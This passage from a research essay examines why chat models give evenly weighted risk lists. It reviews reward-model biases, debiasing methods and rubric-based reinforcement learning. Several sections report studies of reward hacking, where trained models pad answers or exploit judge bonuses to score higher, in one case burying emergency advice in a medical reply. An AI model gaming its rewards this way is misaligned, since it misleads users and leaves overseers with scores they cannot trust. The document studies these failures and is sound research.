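Researchers have several ways to reduce these preferences, but all of them target surface features of an answer. The simplest is to delete the biased data, but when Zhang and colleagues removed every pair that contained a list or bold type, they lost 57% of their data and the reward model became less accurate. They got better results by having the model produce separate scores for quality and format during training, with a penalty if the quality score followed the amount of formatting. This reduced the preference for lists from 92.5% to about 54%, with no loss of overall accuracy.

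Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training data. They took pairs of answers that both lacked an unwanted feature, such as jargon, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. This teaches the reward model that the feature does not make an answer better. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, the model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

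Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although with only 100 pairs this could be chance. A rise would make sense, because the reward models already preferred lists about as much as people did, and training on the new data weakened that preference. The vagueness result suggests that a fairly small amount of data can stop a reward model from favoring shallow breadth, at least on research questions.

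Newer methods avoid retraining the reward model. A reward model's last step uses a set of weights to turn its internal representation of an answer into one score. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only these weights. It finds the patterns in the representation that track features such as length, formatting and confidence. For each new set of answers, it estimates which of these features affect the scores most and reduces their influence.

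Across five reward models, this edit raised accuracy on three tests of bias by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on pairs in which style conflicted with real users' choices, where accuracy rose from 33% to only 51%, about chance level. The effect on a chat model was clearer. Training with the original reward model lengthened the average answer of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 274 words to 331. Training with the edited one lengthened it only to 285, and an LLM judge rated the answers slightly better.

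Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, find the neurons in a reward model whose activity follows length, bold type and three other features. They fix each of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at its median value, so that extra length or bold type can no longer raise the score through them.

The edit had small and mixed effects on accuracy. The paper also reports that a stronger existing correction, which subtracts the estimated effect of length, largely replaced one bias with its opposite in one reward model. Accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on pairs where the better answer was plainer, but fell from 88% to 60% on pairs where the better answer was more elaborate. Shinoda and colleagues' edit mostly avoided this problem, though partly because it changed so little.

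Correcting one fault can also push a model toward another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length, and its average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower. In the clinic's case, a model trained with a length penalty might shorten its answer by dropping the warning that its estimates are rough, while keeping the complaint about the screen layout.

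Testing only the reward model can miss this problem, because it appears only once a chat model has learned to exploit the new scores. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove such biases, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere. They recommend training a chat model with the corrected rewards, then measuring at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of its answers. The later *BiasReducer* experiments did train chat models, and sycophancy fell along with length, but the main results do not include stated confidence.

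None of these fixes would necessarily make a list less even. If a reward model stopped favoring lists, a chat model might describe the clinic's six risks in one paragraph and still give each the same weight, as the earlier Tülu 3 model did in Lambert's example. Correcting for vagueness is more promising because it rewards depth on the most relevant point. But an answer can be specific about every risk, with a paragraph on the screen layout as detailed as the one on the backups.

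### Testing ranked lists against even ones

A direct test would show raters and reward models the same items, ranked and unranked. For the clinic, both versions would contain the same six sentences, one per risk, in the same format. The ranked version would sort them by expected loss and open with a short note that the most serious come first. The even version would put them in random order and open with an equally short note, perhaps that these are six risks to consider, so that length could not explain the result.

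A third version should keep the "most serious first" note but put the risks in the wrong order, with the screen layout at the top and the backups at the bottom. If raters liked this version as much as the correct ranking, they would be rewarding the appearance of judgment, and training on their choices would teach models to sound decisive whether or not they had the order right. A fourth version could name only the backups and the dosage bug, to test whether raters score an answer lower for leaving out small risks.

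The researchers should also ask each rater which answer makes it clearer what matters most and which is better overall. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why both questions are useful. In the study, 21 LLM judges compared pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. They differed mainly in how much weight they gave each quality. In one case, all 19 judges in the analysis found one home-workout plan more specific, and nearly all found the other more insightful, yet they split 8 to 11 on which was better.

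Raters might likewise notice that an answer ranks its risks but give this little weight. That would be fairly easy to fix. Cao and colleagues kept the judges' opinions about individual qualities and learned new weights for them from labeled examples, which raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. New weights would not help if raters failed to notice the ranking at all.

The experiment would need many more comparisons than the 100 pairs per feature that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, because a percentage based on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 points. By the earlier formula, if β were 0.1, even a 55% preference for unranked lists would turn an equal split into 88% unranked. The researchers would need about 780 independent human judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference that small. Reward models take little compute to run, so they could score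 thousands of pairs.

A search found no such experiment. The closest test of item order is by Fein and colleagues, who found that reward models' scores changed with the position of the correct option. Order can therefore affect a reward, but the test used answers to quiz questions and did not involve sorting them by importance. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) gives a reason to expect only a weak effect in human raters. Two doctoral students agreed with more than 85% of an automated method's rankings of answers, and most of their disagreements involved answers that differed only in minor details or emphasis.

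If people can't consistently tell an even list from a ranked one, their labels contain little information about ranking, and a reward model trained on those labels has no basis for scoring one above the other. Under the KL formula, answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had before this stage of training. A model that listed risks evenly beforehand would continue to do so, even though raters hadn't preferred even lists.

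Other results would point to different causes. If people preferred the correct ranking but reward models did not, the reward models would be the cause, and extra training pairs like those Bharadwaj and colleagues made might fix the problem. If people preferred the even list, more of the same preference data would make the problem worse. If both preferred the correct ranking, even lists would have to come from something else, such as rubric-based rewards or norms of caution.

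## How do checklist rewards pay for coverage instead of judgment?

Developers increasingly train chat models with rubrics, which give an answer points for each checklist item it meets. When the score is just the sum of these points, an answer can make up for missing one vital item by including several trivial ones. Experiments on small models suggest that training on such scores leads to long answers that cover more topics but omit or bury the main advice. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and concerns what an answer includes. Less evidence exists about order and emphasis, because most rubrics don't measure them.

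### From a checklist to a reward

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each training question has its own rubric of weighted criteria. The chat model writes several answers to the question. An LLM judge reads each answer and decides, yes or no, whether it meets each criterion. The usual reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

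Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *s* is 1 if the judge's verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. Faults with negative weights, such as invented facts, lower the total. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also describes methods that combine the verdicts differently, for example by having the judge give one overall score based on the whole checklist.

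The last step is to update the model, often with an algorithm called GRPO. GRPO takes a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every answer in the group meets a criterion, or none does, that criterion has no effect on the update, whatever its weight.

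Little is publicly known about how leading laboratories use rubrics. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes people who work through Mercor, a company that sells training data. On one project, hundreds of them wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. OpenAI and Anthropic have been Mercor clients, but the project's managers referred only to "the client". The report adds that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write such standards.

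OpenAI states in its GPT-5.5 system card that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show which rewards it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published methods for training models on written principles, such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment and Anthropic's Constitutional AI. A limited search found no account from either company of how it turns criteria into rewards for its current models. The experiments below show what a weighted sum can do to a small model, but we don't know how far the results apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

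### Trading one vital point for several small ones

Suppose a rubric for the clinic's question gives 5 points for naming the untested backups and 1 point for each of ten minor matters, such as the licences and the screen layout. (This example leaves out the dosage bug to keep the arithmetic simple.) Answer A names the backups and two minor matters and scores 7 out of 15, while Answer B misses the backups but names nine minor matters and scores 9.

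Suppose the model writes four answers during training, one like A and three like B. Their average score is 8.5/15. Answer A scores below average, so the update makes it less likely, even though it is the only answer that warns the clinic about its backups.

One remedy is to group the criteria and award a group's points only if an answer meets every criterion in that group.

| Group | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
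|---|---|---|---|
| Backups and two minor matters | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Four other minor matters | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The last four minor matters | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 4 |

Answer A now wins by 7/15 to 4/15, but this depends on how the points are grouped. The table assumes that B's one missing minor matter is in a group of four. If it were in the same group as the backups, B would complete both groups of four and win with 8/15. With any other pair of minor matters, A would complete no group and score zero, which is harsher on a good short answer than the plain sum was.

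Raising the weight of the backups above 7 would also put A ahead of B. But under all of these schemes, the highest-scoring answer includes all eleven points. It scores 15/15 whether the backups come first or last, so the model is still rewarded for writing a long list and not for ranking it.

### What a weighted sum did to medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this kind of reward by training Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on medical questions whose rubrics typically had 20 to 30 criteria. The researchers then scored the model's answers in two ways on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. *Rubric coverage* was the score on criteria written for each conversation. *Appropriateness* was the score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

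Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Coverage also rose and appropriateness fell in a version of the model twice as large.

In one answer, the trained model advised calling 911 only after 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words. Another user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The criteria were that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care, and that the answer should ask for missing facts or explain what to do in the likely situations.

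The answer about 911 included the vital advice but failed on order and emphasis. A lenient judge may still pass an answer like this. Before training, a judge from the same model family as the training judge passed an answer while a stricter judge failed it on 27.5% of all the physicians' criteria. After training, this figure rose to about 45%.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. The last column shows the results for ProRubric, their alternative to the weighted sum.

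| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice changed the reward about as much as harmless rewording did. A model could drop the advice, name one extra item and score higher. ProRubric penalized needless tests, but deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points. One possible reason is that many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group of checklist items containing that advice, so they had no points in that group to lose.

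### Changing how the points are combined

ProRubric works much like the grouped clinic rubric. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. It also adds a condition that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

The researchers compared ProRubric with simpler changes. Unless otherwise noted in the table, they trained without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

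| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical weights tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
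| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum with a small penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| ProRubric with the same penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely more appropriate. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the loss of appropriateness, since a model can evidently still put the wrong things first in a shorter answer.

Tripling the weights of critical criteria and setting those of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero didn't help either. This suggests that giving serious risks more points may not fix even lists. The reason may be that GRPO scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question. If none of the eight answers meets the critical criterion, tripling its weight changes nothing, while the easier criteria still separate one answer from another.

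Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, or about a third. But having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 worked about as well as ProRubric, and so did giving partial credit for each group. Strict all-or-nothing groups therefore seem unnecessary, as long as the reward doesn't score each criterion separately and add up the results.

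ProRubric also keeps part of the original problem, because it still adds up the points for the groups. One training question came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its original rubric had 32 criteria and 233 points, including 10 for listing urgent warning signs and 8 for stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user had just said. ProRubric sorted these criteria into four groups, including one worth 59 points for recognizing the emergency and one worth 118 for discussing the possible causes. An answer that fails only the emergency group can still score 75%, while one that passes only that group scores 25%.

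The repaired model scored 36.8 on appropriateness, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers point out that the untrained model was not simply better, because its cautious answers failed most of the coverage criteria. A small penalty for moving away from the starting model gave ProRubric a better balance but did little for the weighted sum. Only the largest penalty tested restored most of the weighted-sum model's appropriateness, to 49.3, and it left coverage at just 28.4.

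In medicine, fine-tuning the model to imitate good answers raised appropriateness even higher, to 66.3, with about the same HealthBench coverage as ProRubric, but the model got worse at other tests, such as medical exam questions. Each example answer had the highest rubric score of six candidates. Using a rubric to choose among a few answers may therefore be safer than training against it for hundreds of steps, though the quality of the example answers could also explain the result.

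These experiments used models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots, and language models judged the responses. The main judge agreed with individual physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65 on the benchmark's measure), but it did worse on complex responses. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores but ranked the untrained model, ProRubric and the weighted sum in the same order.

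The effect also varied by subject. On a broader measure of appropriateness, training with a weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. When two judges compared the dialogue answers without a rubric, both preferred the trained model more often than the untrained one. A question about a clinic's software is probably closer to general dialogue than to an emergency consultation, so the effect on everyday advice could be much smaller than in medicine.

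### Missing criteria or a faulty sum?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had reported the same reversal a few months earlier in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, with either a weak or a strong model as the training judge. A weak judge caused its own problems by giving credit for points the answers didn't properly make. By the end of medical training, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected about 65% of the criteria the weak judge had newly marked as met.

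Using a strong judge greatly reduced such errors, but the answers still became worse in other ways. The panel preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but its conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80 and its factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00.

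The instructions for the comparison without a rubric may have increased the contrast by drawing attention to the weaknesses of long lists. Judges were told, sensibly, to score an answer that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The reversal was also milder on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the problem is what rubrics leave out. They had a language model classify 12,956 medical criteria. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms", made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted material made up only 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it might become misleading or bloated. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the model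 met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

*Autorubric* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that the choice of criteria matters. Researchers trained another 4-billion-parameter model on expert-written criteria for following complex instructions, with about seven criteria per prompt. Its answers became 33% shorter, while the number that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The test was small, and the researchers reported the best of ten versions saved during training, but the result still shows that training on a checklist doesn't always produce longer answers.

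ProRubric instead attributes the drop in appropriateness to summing the criterion scores. Its best evidence is that grouping the same criteria, without adding or rewriting any, recovered about a third of the drop, which missing criteria can't explain.

But the same paper also supports Mahmoud and colleagues. In another of its tests, the researchers kept the weighted sum and added one criterion to every rubric, which required an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric.

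Compared with the plain sum, the extra criterion alone added 8.2 points, ProRubric alone added 10.8, and the two together added 17.1. The combined gain is close to the total of the separate gains, which suggests that they address largely separate problems. A sum makes it easy to trade a vital point for trivial ones, and missing criteria leave padding and poor focus unpunished. Even with both changes, the model was still 11 points below its starting score.

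The design of the extra-criterion test favored the missing-criteria explanation. In the weighted-sum version, the new criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, and it closely resembled what the physicians' criteria measured. ProRubric also relies partly on new content, because its failure conditions cover faults that the original rubrics omitted. Removing most of these conditions lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points. In science, grouping the original criteria without rewriting them helped very little, so the wording matters there.

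A judge's biases can skew the reward even if the criteria and the formula are sound. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself. A small model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, and it tended to learn sooner when the feature had already appeared more often in good answers. By analogy, a judge with a slight preference for lists could quickly push a model toward them if the model's better answers already contained lists.

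### Randomly leaving out criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose ignoring a new random 30 to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step and scoring every answer to the same question on the remaining ones. A fixed trick, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy a criterion about organization, then earns reward less reliably.

GPT-4o-mini judged the answers of models of up to 8 billion parameters during training, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers to new questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Late in training on science questions, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit.

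Ignoring about half the criteria raised the average late-training score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with all criteria in use. Dropping similarly worded criteria together helped a little more, because otherwise a near-copy of a dropped criterion could still reward the same trick.

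Most of these results come from a single training run each, and one repeated experiment gives reason for caution. A 4-billion-parameter medical model scored 23.2% without dropout. Two runs with the same dropout setting scored 26.2% and 23.1%, so only the first showed a gain. The improvement in science at the largest model size is more convincing because it is much bigger.

Dropout also doesn't address the trade-off in the clinic example. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropping criteria shrinks the differences between answers by the same proportion on average, so answer B would still lead answer A on average. Some steps would drop the backups criterion, and B would then win by more. The researchers suggest exempting criteria that must never be dropped, but haven't tested this. Their evaluation still uses rubrics, so it can't show whether dropout moves buried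 advice to the top.

Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. It did worse than ordinary training, with a late medical score of 27.0%. The method doesn't weight criteria by importance, so this result isn't direct evidence against giving serious risks more points. But tripling weights also failed in the ProRubric experiments, and together these results suggest that changing the weights is not a dependable fix.

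### Position and relative weight

Most rubric criteria check whether a point is present, and few check where it appears or how much emphasis it gets. For even lists, this matters more than the choice of formula. A ranked list and an even one that include the same eleven points for the clinic both score 15/15. A checklist reward can therefore train a model to write longer lists without training it to prefer an even list to a ranked one of the same length.

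Some rubrics do score where information appears in a reply. Yang and colleagues reproduce one for a question about the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. One of its 16 criteria rewards giving the age range briefly and directly, for example in the first sentence. But others reward a separate section headed "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and using each of two medical synonyms at least twice. A reply that gave only the correct age range, in one sentence, would fail most of the 16 criteria.

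The rubric-writing instructions in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) warn against letting a model score well through excessive length or "superficial element coverage". But the judge in that system still receives one criterion at a time, and the reward combines the results by weight. An answer gets no reward for emphasizing the backups over the screen layout unless one of the criteria covers that emphasis.

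Such criteria would be easy to write for the clinic. They could require the answer to name the untested backups before any minor risk, tell the manager not to switch over until someone has restored a backup, and spend no more than a sentence on the screen layout. A judge could check each one with a yes or no. But the rubric's writer would have to know the right order in advance and avoid forcing an order on risks that are about equal. The formula would still matter, because if putting the backups first earned only 1 point in a weighted sum, a model could mention them late and make up the loss by naming one more minor risk.

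## Do norms of caution explain even lists, and are they justified?

A model might also list risks evenly out of caution, either because its developer discourages it from pressing its own judgment on users or because training has taught it to avoid claims that could turn out wrong. The developers' published guidance doesn't call for even lists, and most of it favors prioritizing. Studies of hedging count cautious words but don't measure reluctance to rank, so they can't show whether caution explains even lists. The best arguments for caution support complete lists more than even ones, and experiments on drug advertisements suggest that adding minor risks without emphasis makes the serious ones seem milder.

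### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, it rewrote the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An even list does little to support human agency, because a manager who can't tell whether the backups matter more than the screen layout will struggle to choose well.

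The Spec also keeps a default of approaching questions objectively. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model shouldn't pick a side because it guesses that the user would like it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override such defaults, while tone and style can shift with the context. A model can be objective and still rank risks. Deciding that untested backups threaten a clinic more than an ugly screen does takes judgment, but the judgment isn't partisan, and treating the two as equal would be less accurate. A model could still apply the default too broadly and treat every statement about importance as an opinion to withhold, though this is a guess that no study here tests.

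Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to flaws in a plan. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a person's view could change after hearing about "overlooked consequences" or reflecting longer. But a model that privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". Mowshowitz takes this to mean the model should warn people when they are about to do something foolish and then let them do it. On this reading, the model should tell the clinic's manager plainly that nobody has tested the backups, and let the manager choose the date of the move. To give that warning, the model must first identify the backups as the risk that matters.

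One part of the guidance could encourage longer lists. Mowshowitz summarizes it as telling the model to cover all its bases, where possible, when a question is ambiguous. "What could go wrong?" is ambiguous because the user hasn't said what would count as going wrong. The model could still follow this guidance without giving every possibility the same space. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. For ranking, those would be cases where two risks are close or the order depends on the user's values.

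OpenAI's March article reproduces an example about caveats in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply starts on the plan, while the disapproved one opens with ethical questions the user didn't ask about. But the approved reply begins by listing "heavy regulation, competitive market, and unique challenges" without indicating which is worst. This is only an opening sentence, but it suggests that the example's writers were not looking for evenness as a fault.

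The October rewrite dropped most of the detailed style guidance, and style is now supposed to adapt to what people prefer. Since annotators tend to prefer lists, this could lead to more lists. OpenAI's product updates have gone the other way. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant was meant to produce "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses", and an October update made GPT-6 more concise for people on free and low-cost plans. Both updates were meant to fix length or bullets, not evenness.

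Earlier versions of the Spec struck a similar balance. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* told models to help users make their own best decisions without "steering users with an agenda". The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) listed expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need for an informed decision among the ways to limit the harm from a model's errors. Neither passage treats uncertainty as a reason to withhold a judgment.

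Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes much the same position. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Anthropic lists needless caveats as a fault of overcautious models, wants Claude to convey how confident it is, and discourages deliberate vagueness. It does ask for balance on contested political topics, but that doesn't cover advice about a clinic's backups.

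None of this shows how the models behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). The company gives several reasons in the March article. Training can lag behind the document and can't cover every situation, and a model can give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons. Training can also teach unintended behavior, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug. Rewards that favor lists and coverage would fit this last case. If current models do list risks evenly, an accident of training is a better explanation than an instruction from the developer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) instead says models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

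### Confident facts and missing judgments

*Hedging* is wording or structure that avoids committing to a claim or judgment. Hedged wording, such as "there appears to be", is easy to count, and preference training can increase it. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) took 96 answers about images from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that handles pictures and text. They softened the wording and added stock openings that mentioned the image, without changing the underlying claims. All three LLM judges then gave the answers higher scores. The average from one judge, GPT-5.5, rose from 2.13 to 2.29. Each judge also marked one to three fewer answers as containing invented content.

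The training data showed the same preference. In a large set of answer pairs labeled by LLM judges, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After training on those pairs, LLaVA used 2.3 times as many hedges as before, a larger difference than the one in the data. The scoring experiment added hedges and stock openings together, so it can't show how much each affected the scores.

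The result seems to conflict with Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models penalize uncertainty, but wording may explain the difference. Readers take "I'm not entirely sure" as a warning that the model might be wrong, whereas "there appears to be a dog" sounds like careful observation. Training could therefore encourage phrases that sound careful while discouraging the admissions that would help readers most. The two studies also used different judges and tasks, so wording is only one possible explanation.

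Other models hedge too little. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked in full and again with the main subject left out. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was still a poor predictor of error, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing.

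The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which probably removed some hedges, and set reasoning to its lowest level or turned it off. The two people who coded the hedges also agreed poorly at first (a kappa of 0.498) and reached full agreement only after rereading the definitions and scoring again. The exact percentages may not apply to ordinary chats, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that models are cautious about everything.

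A model can state facts too confidently and still avoid judging their importance, because these are separate commitments. A reply to the clinic might state flatly that the backups are untested, the vendor will be late and staff will dislike the layout. The claim about the vendor is overconfident, since the chance of a delay is only 40%, yet the reply never compares the three problems. Counting words like "might" would miss this hedging because it is in the structure of the reply.

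Different incentives could produce this combination. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that tests which score only accuracy encourage guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than no answer. Importance seldom has an answer key. Suppose a grader agrees with a model's ranking with probability *q*, gives it *g* points for a ranking the grader agrees with and takes away *l* points for one the grader disputes. Ranking then raises the expected score only if:

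*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *l*

Suppose a ranking has an 80% chance of being accepted. If a disputed ranking loses as many points as an accepted one earns, ranking is well worthwhile. If it loses five times as many, the expected gain is 0.8 and the expected loss is 1.0, so the model scores better by leaving the ranking out. Under a checklist with no criterion for order, an accepted ranking earns nothing, so ranking can never help. The same training could therefore reward a model for stating facts boldly while being timid about comparing risks.

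This account is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. One could test it by scoring the same answers for hedged wording and evenness. If general caution caused both, the answers with the most hedges should also be the most even. If the two were unrelated, training a model to drop words like "might" and "appears" would leave its lists as even as before.

### Copying legal risk writing

Models learn to write from human text, and much human writing about risk is exhaustive for legal reasons. *More risks can feel less risky* (Zikmund-Fisher, 2017) explains that in the United States, an advertisement promoting a medicine to the public must disclose each specific side-effect risk. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) traces the long list read out near the end of television advertisements to federal rules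 from the late 1990s that called for a fair balance between benefits and risks. A company that omits a side effect risks trouble with the regulator, while adding a minor one such as dry mouth takes only a second of airtime.

Models plausibly picked up the habit from such text, but a limited search found no study that tests this. Not all legal writing lists risks evenly. A model that closely imitated prospectuses written under the European Union's rules would learn some ranking from them. People also write plenty of repair guides and forum posts telling readers what to check first.

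If imitation were the main cause, models should list risks evenly before any preference training, and their lists should be more even for medicines and investments than for camping trips, because lawyers have written less of the text about camping. The Tülu 3 example fits the first prediction, since the version without preference tuning already gave an even list of difficulties. But that is one answer from one model, which had already been trained on example answers. A developer could test the idea properly by training two small models, one with legal and regulatory text and one without, and comparing their lists.

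### The case for even lists

Whatever causes them, even lists might be the right default. The strongest argument is that the model doesn't know what the user cares about. A clinic may refuse to trade patient safety for lower licence fees, however large the saving, and the model can't learn this from a one-line question. A chatbot also gives similar advice to a very large number of people, so ranking by the wrong values would push them all in the same direction, whereas a human adviser who made the same mistake would mislead one client. Some evidence supports this concern, since the models that Avnat and colleagues tested gave even less priority to lifestyle advice than physicians did, despite its large benefits.

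Leaving out a risk can also be far worse than including an unnecessary one. If an extra item takes half a minute to read and the manager's time costs $60 an hour, reading it costs 50 cents. The smallest risk in the clinic's table, complaints about the screen layout, has an expected loss of $400. Mentioning it is worthwhile if doing so has even a 1 in 800 chance of preventing the complaints. By this calculation, all six risks belong on the list, and so would many smaller ones.

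Some lists also need to be complete. A patient who consents to an operation is entitled to hear about risks that the surgeon considers minor, because slight numbness in one finger may matter a great deal to a violinist. A pilot's checklist works because the crew goes through every item, and highlighting the important ones might tempt them to skip the rest.

Finally, equal weights can work well. In a 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that a formula giving every predictor the same weight often forecasts outcomes such as students' later grades better than expert judges do. It can also beat a formula with fitted weights when there isn't enough data to fit them reliably. On this argument, a language model whose severity estimates are noisy may do less harm by ignoring them.

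These arguments are good, but the ones about omission and consent are reasons to list every risk, and a complete list doesn't have to be even. A surgeon can name every risk and still say which one worries her most. The comparison to checklists works only if someone will act on every item, and a manager with one week before the move won't act on them all.

Dawes's result also depends on how unequal the true weights are. Suppose the clinic's six problems are equally common among clinics and occur independently, and someone ranks clinics by risk by counting how many of the problems each has. If the true weights were proportional to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the count would have a correlation of 0.90 with the clinics' total risk. With the expected losses in the clinic's table as the weights, the correlation falls to 0.64. Equal weights are a good approximation when the largest risk is a few times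 the smallest, but a poor one when it is 100 times the smallest. Dawes's formulas also combine several cues into one forecast, whereas the manager needs to know which problem to fix, and equal weights don't rank the problems.

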